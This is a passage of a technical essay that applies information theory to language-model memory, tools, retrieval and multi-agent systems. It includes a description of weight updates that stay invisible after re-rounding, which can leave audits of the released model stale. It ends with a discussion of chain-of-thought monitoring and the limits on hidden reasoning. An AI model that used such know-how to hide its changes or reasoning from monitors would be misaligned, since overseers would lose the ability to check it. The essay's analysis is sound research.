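Whichever convention people choose, they have to apply it to the whole system. If a transformer counts as a finite-state machine because its window is limited, so does an agent with a disk, and so does every system in Cui and colleagues' table. The useful difference between these systems is how much memory each can gain without a new model. A terabyte disk holds nearly half a million times as many bits as a window of a million tokens.

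### When the weights change

All these results assume that the weights stay fixed during use. If the system updates them as it works, the weights become another writable memory, and each update changes the function T. Test results and feature inventories from before an update may no longer describe T afterward.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, show how easy such a change is to miss. Many models store each weight as a 4-bit code, and an interval of values rounds to the same code. Their method writes new facts by moving weights within these intervals. Rounding the weights again gives back the released file exactly, although the running model has learned new facts. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one.

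The counting bound on stored facts still holds, but it must include the extra digits that record where each weight lies in its interval. Space in the intervals also runs out. In one set of experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues estimated that a long series of updates could store at most about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as the first update. Rounding the weights to new codes makes room for more but also produces a new file.

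## Retrieval and tools

The counting bound on stored facts limits a model with 16-bit weights to 16 bits per weight. Trained models have been measured storing far less. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on facts such as those in invented biographies. They calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to recall the facts as accurately as it did, then divided by its number of parameters. The result was 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter had only 8 bits.

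In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, so there was nothing to learn except the strings themselves. If a model gives a string probability p, an ideal compression program that uses the model can store the string in −log₂ p bits. The number of bits this saves is the amount the model has memorized. As the dataset grew, the total memorized rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit models and 3.83 for 32-bit ones. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the capacity by only 9%.

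*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, gives the usual range as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a newer, lower measurement of 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorized random labels. It notes that such maxima are amounts that training achieved, not upper limits. This is also true of the other figures, so the safe number for claiming that a model could not have stored something is still 16 bits per parameter.

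### An account in bits

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, or two gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

If the vocabulary has 2¹⁷ tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a retrieved passage of 1,000 tokens carries at most 17,000 bits. Ordinary text carries less because it is predictable.

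| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Query that picks one document in a billion | 30 |
| One retrieved passage | at most 1.7 × 10⁴ |
| A run that reads 100 passages | at most 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| 8 billion parameters, at 2 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same parameters, at 16 bits each | at most 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| A collection of a billion passages | at most 1.7 × 10¹³ |

Let S be some facts about the world, W the weights, Q the user's question and R₁ to R_T the passages retrieved during a run. Then

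I(S; W, Q, R₁, …, R_T) ≤ I(S; W, Q) + total length of the passages in bits

The data-processing inequality implies that the model's later output can't contain more information about S than the retrieved passages supply. A run that reads 100 passages can't reproduce an archive of ten million random tokens, because the archive holds 170 million bits and the passages supply at most 1.7 million.

The account puts no such limit on how many different questions the system can answer over many runs, because each run can fetch a different passage and the collection may hold a thousand times as much information as the weights. So a measured capacity of 2 bits per parameter limits only what a model can recall without looking anything up.

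The system sends information out in its query. A search engine that always gives the same result for the same query can return at most 2^q different results to queries of q bits, so choosing one document among a billion takes about 30 bits (log₂ 10⁹). These fit into two tokens if the documents are numbered. The system has to get those bits from the user's question, its weights or earlier search results, and a large collection doesn't help if the system has no idea what to search for.

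### When a few bits are enough

Suppose that a task requires a random 40-bit password. Without it, a single guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. With it, success is certain, and 40 bits fit into three tokens. In general, a message of k bits can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^k:

P(success with the message) ≤ 2^k × P(best success without it)

To see why, imagine a system that picks a message at random instead of receiving the real one. It picks the real message with probability at least 2^(−k), and when it does, it behaves exactly as a system that received the message would.

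A yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the chance of success, for example from 50% to 100%. For a passage of 17,000 bits, the maximum factor is 2^17,000, which is so large that the inequality rules out almost nothing.

Repeated answers can reveal much more than a single answer. Suppose a password has eight characters from an alphabet of 32, which allows about a trillion possibilities. If a login page accepts or rejects only whole passwords, each failed attempt eliminates one of them. An attacker could find the password within 256 attempts if the page checked one character at a time, even though each reply would still be a single yes or no.

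Automatic tests work the same way. If a model's programs are right one time in a hundred, a reliable test lets it keep trying until one passes, which takes a hundred attempts on average. Each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly all are failures. Anyone who argues that a system can't do a task because it receives little information must first work out how much more information the system needs.

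### Facts in the weights or in a database

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare the two places where a system can keep facts. Their facts consist of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". If the values are arbitrary, a model that answers from its weights needs

P ≥ (number of names / b) × Σ log₂(number of possible values)

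where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits in each, and the sum runs over the attributes. The proof is the counting argument for yes-or-no answers, extended to answers with more than two possible values.

In their experiments, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to 31.2 bits per person. An 8-billion-parameter model that stored 2 bits per parameter could hold these facts for about 500 million people, if it stored nothing else.

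With a database, a single transformer with at most eight layers can answer for any number of people. Its number of parameters grows only with the square of the number of attributes. The construction works as follows:

1. The model identifies the attribute from the fixed wording of the question.
2. It writes the opening of a database query for that attribute.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
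4. When the database returns the value, the model copies it into the answer.

The model doesn't need to store any information about the people. All 31.2 bits per person are still in the system, but they are in the database. The theorem assumes that the database is correct, and that questions and queries follow fixed templates and fit into the context window. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

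Houliston and colleagues tested this with two-layer models of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. To recall at least 95% of the facts from its weights, a model needed about 8 more parameters for each extra fact, or roughly one bit per parameter. Models needed fewer parameters when family members shared some of their values, as the counting argument predicts for facts that are not independent.

The models trained to use a database needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to around 1,000 facts. Below that number, they memorized the answers despite having the database, and on a new database they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. They learned to look answers up only when there were more facts. A tool listed among a system's channels may therefore carry much less information in practice than it could.

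The researchers also taught up to 50,000 new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Storing the facts in the weights lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, with the largest drops in the smaller models. Teaching the models to query a database instead left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps. But recall from the weights uses fewer resources when answering, because it needs no query.

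### Tools that calculate

A database adds information about the world, while a code interpreter without access to outside data adds only computation.

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, describe the benefit of a calculator in terms of stored information. Their task is to decide whether a + b = c, with a and b below some number M. They state that without a tool, any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store information about the training examples in its weights, and that the amount must grow at least as fast as M³. With a tool that checks sums perfectly, the weights don't need to store any of this information.

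Taken literally, the claim about learners without a tool is too strong. A learner could ignore its examples and always produce the same weights, chosen so that the model adds correctly. The model would make no errors, and its weights would contain no information about the examples. Such weights are possible because even an AC0 circuit can add. The M³ figure suits a learner that must treat every sum as a separate fact, but addition follows a short rule.

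Their experiment supports the more modest claim that a tool can make up for weights that have not learned a rule reliably. As the number of three-digit calculations to check increased, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell sharply, while that of a 3-billion-parameter model stayed steady. When the smaller model could write and run code, most of the drop disappeared.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a model with a tool can reach answers that the same model can't realistically reach by writing text. They use a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input recurs. A model that can't consult the box has to guess the string, so

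P(text only) = P(with tool) × 2^(−m)

This is the password case again, where m bits make the largest difference they can. The theorem assumes that the box is the only source of the string. Cryptographers use random oracles to stand for functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published algorithm, and a model could in principle work through it in writing. The theorem therefore fits searches and sensor readings better than it fits code. Lin and Xu informally extend the argument to search and point out that the results don't need to be the same every time.

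A second theorem by Lin and Xu does apply to code. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write as a program, but a model that writes out every check needs at least ten million tokens. For any token limit, there is a problem size beyond which the text-only model can't finish but the program still fits.

The theorem compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it doesn't rule out reaching the same answer with a different one. For example, a program might add the numbers from 1 to ten million in a loop, while a model without code can find the sum in one line with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The proof also counts only tokens, not the interpreter's running time. If a real interpreter stops after a minute, the system's designer has to account for that limit separately.

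In Lin and Xu's experiments, Qwen3-8B solved competition problems with and without code. These are the percentages of problems solved, without and then with code, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right:

| Benchmark | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 → 78.3 | 90.0 → 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 → 68.4 | 86.7 → 96.7 |
| 512 hard problems from Omni-MATH | 35.9 → 51.3 | 68.4 → 82.0 |

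The model with code still outperformed the text-only model after 256 attempts, so code did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve. Even on the most abstract problems, the advantage was about 9 percentage points. But the model with code had received extra training, while the text-only model was ordinary Qwen3-8B, so access to code may not explain the whole gap.

Of the Omni-MATH problems, 15.4% were solvable only with code and 1.8% only without it. In theory, a model with a tool can do everything the text-only model can, because it doesn't have to use the tool. The 1.8% may be partly chance, but a trained model also won't necessarily avoid the tool when text alone would work better.

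These scores are already out of date. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that two open models that could run code, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, although GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 66.4%.

### The Deterministic Horizon

Code should help most when a long calculation has to be exact. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how long such a calculation can get before unaided models fail. In their main puzzle, a model receives a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to list swaps of neighbouring items that produce a given order. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which ranges from 1 to 60.

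Repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always solves the puzzle in the fewest swaps, so the difficulty is keeping track of the row rather than planning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which a model's accuracy without tools falls to 50%. It was between 19 and 31 for the twelve models they tested. They also tried telling models the length of the shortest solution, and giving them a program that solves the puzzle exactly. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers on puzzles deeper than 20, are:

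| Model | Reasoning alone | Told the shortest length | With the solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 22.1 | 78.3 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 34.2 | 89.7 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8 | 33.4 | 87.9 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 93.6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 45.9 | 93.1 | 29 |

Across twelve models, accuracy was 17% to 42% without the solver and 76% to 94% with it. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one point. On tasks drawn from software repair, web navigation and database queries, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21% to 36% without a tool and 84% to 93% with one.

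Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. If the chance of a mistake at step i is ε + ci, then the chance of completing m steps without one is at most

exp(−εm − cm(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, they use ε = 0.02 and c = 0.001, which gives 50% accuracy at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 0.02, the model would reach about 35 steps. They fitted these values to the same accuracy curve, so the good match isn't an independent test. By the same formula, GPT-4o's horizon falls to between two and three steps if a user requires 95% accuracy.

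The cause of the rising error rate is less certain. Guo and colleagues suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows, and they derive a limit on how many different states one attention layer can distinguish. With their estimates for GPT-4o, that limit is about 2^18,425 states, while a row of 16 items has only about 2^44 arrangements. They acknowledge that this limit on total capacity does not cause the failures. The increase in attention spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their explanation requires.

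They argue for an architectural ceiling because further training on 5,000 shortest solutions improved Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.9 points, but this result covers one small model and one training method. In work by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers tracked five cups through 128 moves without an error, so a ceiling at 20 or 30 steps does not apply to all transformers, although five cups have far fewer arrangements than 16 items. The horizon is best treated as a measurement of particular models, all from 2025 or earlier, on particular tasks.

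The solver improved results at every depth, although the name may also suggest that tools help only beyond the horizon. The solver handled the entire puzzle, so the model only had to state the problem and copy out the solution. The model still failed in 6% to 24% of cases because of mistakes in formatting, reading or copying. Guo and colleagues didn't test tools that make errors, so they regard the gap between the two conditions as an upper bound on the benefit of delegation.

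### What one search can return

Many systems search with embeddings. A model turns each document and the query into vectors, which are lists of d numbers, and the software returns the k documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that d limits which sets of documents such a search can return.

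Let there be n documents, and let all vectors have length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores all of them above all the others by at least 2γ. Then

d ≥ log(number of sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is geometric. If two queries return different sets with this margin, their vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The larger ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

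In the units of the account above, each dimension of the query carries at most log₂(1 + 1/γ) bits. Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they consider typical, and which gives about 3.5 bits. Picking one document in a billion then takes at least nine dimensions. Picking larger sets takes many more:

| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
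| One billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. No such search can return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a billion with that margin. But the theorem doesn't identify the sets that can't be returned, and users may never want them.

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to find out whether simple requests also cause trouble. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two correct documents, chosen from a group of 46 so that the queries cover nearly every possible pair. Leading embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results.

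The theorem can't explain this failure, because it requires only three dimensions for all pairs among 46 documents. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough. Larger embeddings scored better, but models with thousands of dimensions still failed at a task that 12 dimensions can represent, so most of the difficulty must lie in how the models turn text into vectors. Training one model on similar examples hardly helped, and it still found at most 2.8% of the correct documents in its top ten.

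Other ways of searching have different weaknesses. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. In a 46-document version, replacing the items in the documents with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and one of the embedding models' scores by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, read all 46 documents at once and answered all 1,000 queries correctly, but reading a billion documents for every query would be far too expensive.

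The theorem also concerns a single query, but an agent can search several times and combine the results. If no two documents have the same vector, a query that matches one document's vector exactly will rank that document first, so k separate searches can collect any set of k documents. The limit on one embedding query therefore affects how many queries the agent needs. The agent has to work out what to search for in each one, and each search is another opportunity for error.

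### Wrong results and misplaced trust

The number of bits in a passage limits how much information it can add, and the limit is the same whether the passage is true or false. A tool that sometimes answers wrongly supplies less information than its replies could carry, like the clerk's telephone line. A system that treats every reply as certain can perform even worse than that smaller amount of information would allow, as the electron experiment showed.

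When correct solutions are rare, many of the solutions a checker accepts can be wrong even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose one proposed solution in a hundred is right, and the checker accepts every right solution and one in a hundred wrong ones. About half of the accepted solutions will be wrong. More attempts by the model will produce more accepted solutions without changing that proportion.

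Kang and colleagues use a tool as a filter of this kind. Their system discards solutions that fail the tool's check, then picks the one that a language model rates highest among the rest. They prove that, in a simplified case where half of the proposed answers are right, the final choice improves as a checker gets better at rejecting wrong answers. But if the filter rejects a correct solution, for example because the model wrote the checking program badly, the system can no longer choose that solution.

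A tool can change how a model reasons even when the tool's output is correct. Megagon describes research accepted for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in which tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools won direct comparisons of reasoning up to 41.5% more often. Models with tools tended to use the output as a shortcut and leave out the justification. Tools therefore help a user who needs only the answer, but they leave less justification for someone who has to check the answer by reading the reasoning.

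## Groups of agents

A message from another agent enters the context window the same way a search result does. The message is an exchange and can add information if the boundary encloses a single agent, but it only moves information within the system if the boundary encloses the whole group.

### What two agents know together

Suppose agents A and B each hear one of the clerk's two noisy telephone calls about a coin, so each has 0.53 bits about it. If A passes its reading to B, B has 0.74 bits, and if B replies with its own reading, so does A. Nothing they write to each other afterwards can raise that figure, because all of it depends on the coin only through the two calls. Let S be a fact about the outside world, X_A and X_B everything the agents hold at the start, and M everything they later write. By the data-processing inequality,

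I(S; M) ≤ I(S; X_A, X_B)

This holds whether they exchange words or unreadable vectors.

The right-hand side of the bound is the information the agents hold jointly, which can be more than the sum of what each holds alone. Let S be a random digit that opens a lock. Agent A holds another random digit R, and agent B holds the last digit of R + S. Neither has any information about S alone, but if one sends its digit to the other, the recipient can work out S. A group can therefore discover a fact that no member knew, provided that its members jointly held the information needed to derive it. Copies of one model with the same prompt all hold the same information, so they gain none by pooling it. Without a weather service, ten thousand copies have no more information about this morning's temperature in Oslo than one does.

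The number of bits in a message doesn't determine how useful it is. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) describes two specialists who each know the only time slot when their provider is free. A coordinator has to find out whether the two slots match. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist reports one digit of their slot's number. The coordinator can then check individual records with questions such as "is the first provider's slot 37?".

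If both specialists report the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot fits both reports, so two checks are enough. The specialists send the same number of bits in both cases.

### Information and computation

Ao and colleagues write a planner's risk of a wrong decision as

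V(H) + e(H)

H is everything the planner has received, V(H) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with it, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it imperfectly. Discussion among agents who all have H can reduce e(H), but only new access to a source can reduce V(H). For a mathematical question that the axioms settle, V(H) is zero from the start, so all the risk is e(H).

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a large reduction of this second kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can. They showed that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The agents finished the proof about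 88 hours after the first of them started, using 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

No agent measured a fluid. Like a program that factors a large number, the agents made usable an answer that was already implied.

The group was not closed, however. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff also gave them other agents' solution to a related problem, passed ideas between groups, and replaced the model partway through with a version that had been trained further. The staff had started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. A rumour contains few bits, but it can affect which problem people spend computing power on.

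Part of the dispute over credit is about what information had crossed the system's boundary before the run. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a research direction from their work, and whether private material from OpenAI's coding tool had played a role. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The answer affects who deserves credit and what the agents can be said to have done unaided, but not whether the proof is correct.

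Ordinary information theory assigns no new information to a derivation, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define measures for an observer with a time limit T. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

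|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data. At the minimum, the first term is the "epiplexity", the structure that the observer can learn from the data. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can increase the second quantity. It stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits that no fast program can distinguish from random ones. The output's ordinary entropy is only k bits, but its entropy for a fast observer is close to n. This theorem assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture. The output contains almost no structure that the observer could learn.

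Other computations do produce learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 applications of a simple rule. With rule 15 the models quickly learned all there was to learn, and with rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving as computing power increased. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so neither program length nor running time determines how much structure a program produces. None of these outputs contains any information about the clerk's coin.

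### One agent or several at equal cost

Agents that share a task also have to split its computing budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the data-processing inequality to argue for a single agent. Let C be everything in one agent's context, and M a message computed from C for another agent. The lowest possible error from reading C is no higher than from reading M, because a reader of C can compute M and then do whatever the recipient would have done.

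They tested this on questions that need several facts in sequence, with four models, two benchmarks and equal limits on reasoning tokens. These are the average percentages of correct answers for some of the designs:

| Token limit | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
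| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, no design had room for useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent was usually best or statistically tied for best. The inequality can't explain the size of the gaps, because it also allows a message to lose nothing. It compares the best possible readers of C and M, and real models fall short of both. In a debate, every debater can also read the whole question, so messages are not the only source of information.

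The argument for a single agent also assumes that it makes full use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones or with a mask symbol, the agents working in sequence did better than the single agent, but at 30% the single agent was still ahead. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison may not hold when a task requires separate contexts or outside tools. If the agents use tools to look things up, the group is no longer a closed system.

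Length alone can have the same effect as corruption. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. In one design, a single agent kept the whole history in its context. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent. These are the percentages of ledgers with the correct final balance:

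| Transactions | One agent | Relay of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. The relay wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, but about the same number on the longest.

Anchan and Sen also derive when a relay should win. They measure loss as −ln of the chance of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. Let each token of context add λ to the loss of a step, each step add k tokens, each note have s tokens, and each handoff lose h. If every agent does one step, the relay wins when the number of steps exceeds

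2(h + λs) / (λk)

With their illustrative values of λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, the relay does better from 22 steps on. If λ is zero, a longer context does no harm and the relay never does better, which agrees with Tran and Kiela. A single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its context would gain as much as the relay, so the benefit comes from managing the context and doesn't require a second agent.

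Debate has a limit of its own. *Debate or Vote* models each agent's belief in the correct answer as a probability p that it updates after reading its neighbours' answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if the neighbours' average belief equals the agent's own, then

E[p after the round] = p before the round

A belief of 60% may rise or fall in a single debate, but on average it stays at 60%. This result assumes that every answer has the same weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the correct answer rises on average if agents attach confidence scores that tend to be higher when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a majority vote if some answer in the pool strongly fits the correct concept. These results don't conflict, because each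 makes a different assumption about how agents recognize a good answer.

### Bits, rounds and total computation

Adding agents can save time without reducing the total work. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) divides an input of length N equally among w agents and measures three quantities. Size is the total number of steps taken by all agents, depth is the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, and communication is the number of times an agent sends a token.

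They prove that one agent can always imitate the group with the same size, up to a constant factor, by playing each agent in turn. This assumes that its context window can hold all the text. The effect of splitting the input on depth and communication depends on the task:

| Task | Size | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value stored under a key | w | constant | constant |
| Track a state through N updates | N | N/w + log w | w |
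| Follow k lookups in sequence | wk | k | k |

All entries leave out constant factors, and the sizes and depths for the last two tasks are what known methods achieve.

One agent needs about 1,024 steps to compute the parity of 1,024 bits. With 32 agents, each can handle 32 bits, and they can then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, for a depth of about 37. The total work is still about 1,024 steps. For a question such as "who is the boss of George's friend?", extra agents can hold more facts, but no agent can look up the boss until one has found the friend.

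Majority voting can require far more agents than this kind of cooperation. If each agent sees all N bits and can write a chain of only about log N tokens, computing parity by vote takes a number of agents that grows exponentially in some power of N, whereas N agents are enough if they combine partial results. The proofs are for transformers with hard attention and allow a different transformer for each input length. In experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, combining partial results worked better than voting for computing parity, especially on longer inputs. On chains of four lookups, voting sometimes did better, probably because each round of messages is another chance for error.

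### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. A system that makes independent errors on 0.1% of moves has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of completing it without an error. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With twenty disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the chance of completing it without an error is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

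*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the ten-disk puzzle with the algorithm in the prompt, and found that their failures fit an accumulation of small random errors. Voting can remove errors of this kind. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, each model call makes just one move:

1. The call receives the strategy, the current position of all the disks and the previous move.
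2. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. Software repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning position goes into the calls for the next move.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance of completing s moves is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For twenty disks and p = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
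|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 35% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of s. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of k = 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Splitting the task keeps the cost of voting down because two calls agree only if they match on every requested move, and long sequences rarely match. If each call made m moves, the cost would grow roughly as p^(−m). With p = 0.999, runs of 1,000 moves would cost nearly three times as much as single moves, and runs of 10,000 moves about 22,000 times as much. Handoffs must also lose almost no information, and here each one contains the complete position.

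This tested execution, since the prompt supplied the strategy. A short program could solve the same puzzle. The theorem does not cover tasks that nobody knows how to divide, or tasks whose steps the model does not usually answer correctly.

### Errors that agents share

Voting removes only the errors that differ between votes. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a model in which each answer is wrong with probability ε. With probability ρ, all the votes on a question are copies of a single answer, and otherwise they are independent. As the number of votes grows, the chance that the majority is wrong falls towards ρε.

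Suppose ε is 0.1% and the votes are copies on 1% of moves. The floor is then 10⁻⁵ per move, and the chance of completing the twenty-disk puzzle is about one in 36,000, however many votes the system collects. A 95% chance would require copying on fewer than about one move in 20,000.

More generally, the floor is the share of questions on which the model is more likely to be wrong than right. An average error rate doesn't reveal this share. Voting can solve the puzzle if the model is wrong on a random 0.1% of attempts, but not if it always fails at the same 0.1% of positions, because a single such position among the million would spoil the solution.

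Meyerson and colleagues found signs of shared errors. If errors were independent, they expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, so the system discarded answers above 750 tokens and any with the wrong format. This reduced the shared errors, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models when discarding answers isn't enough.

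### Training on a model's own output

When a model learns from text it wrote itself, its successive versions form another closed group. If the first version learned about the world from dataset D, later versions depend on the world only through D, so they can't gain information about the world. They may lose some, and researchers call severe loss of this kind model collapse.

In a simplified example of this loss, a model is a list of items and their frequencies. Each version generates n items at random according to its frequencies, and the next version copies the frequencies in that sample. An item with frequency q is missing from the sample with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 37% if n is a million and q is one in a million. Once an item is missing from a sample, it never returns.

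Common items last much longer. The chance that two randomly chosen items differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation, so it takes about 690,000 generations to halve when n is a million. Tests of typical output could therefore look normal long after many rare facts had disappeared. Neural networks also make systematic errors, which could speed up the decay but are not included in this calculation.

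Outside data changes the result. Suppose that a share a of each training set comes from the original source. An item that has vanished then has an expected frequency after t generations of

q(1 − (1 − a)^t)

It regains half its original frequency in about seven generations when a = 10%. Keeping the old dataset D also protects the items in it, but only new data can add facts that D lacks.

A verifier can improve the model without any new observations. The earlier checker, for example, accepts every right solution and one in a hundred wrong ones. If its mistakes are random and each new version of the model reproduces the accepted solutions in the same proportions, the share of right solutions rises from 1% to 50% after one round and to 99% after two. But if the checker always accepts the same 1% of wrong solutions, the share stays at 50% after the first round, because every wrong solution that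 passed once passes again.

AlphaZero learned chess in a closed loop with a reliable verifier. It used no human games, and the rules determined who won each game it played against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that it became superhuman and filled megabytes of weights, although the rules and the training algorithm are short. In their terms, the computation created structure that a bounded observer could learn. The rules of chess settle every question about chess. If the material inside the loop doesn't settle a question, such as what the temperature is in Oslo, a verifier helps only if it has access to the outside world.

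## Limits on hidden reasoning over a whole run

Written reasoning, text memories and messages between agents let a system carry out far more steps in sequence than one forward pass allows, and they leave text that people can read. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that this text can help with oversight. A transformer can do only so many steps in sequence before it produces a token, so if a task needs much longer serial reasoning, some of that reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought. A monitor (a person or program that reads the chain) then has a chance to notice a harmful plan.

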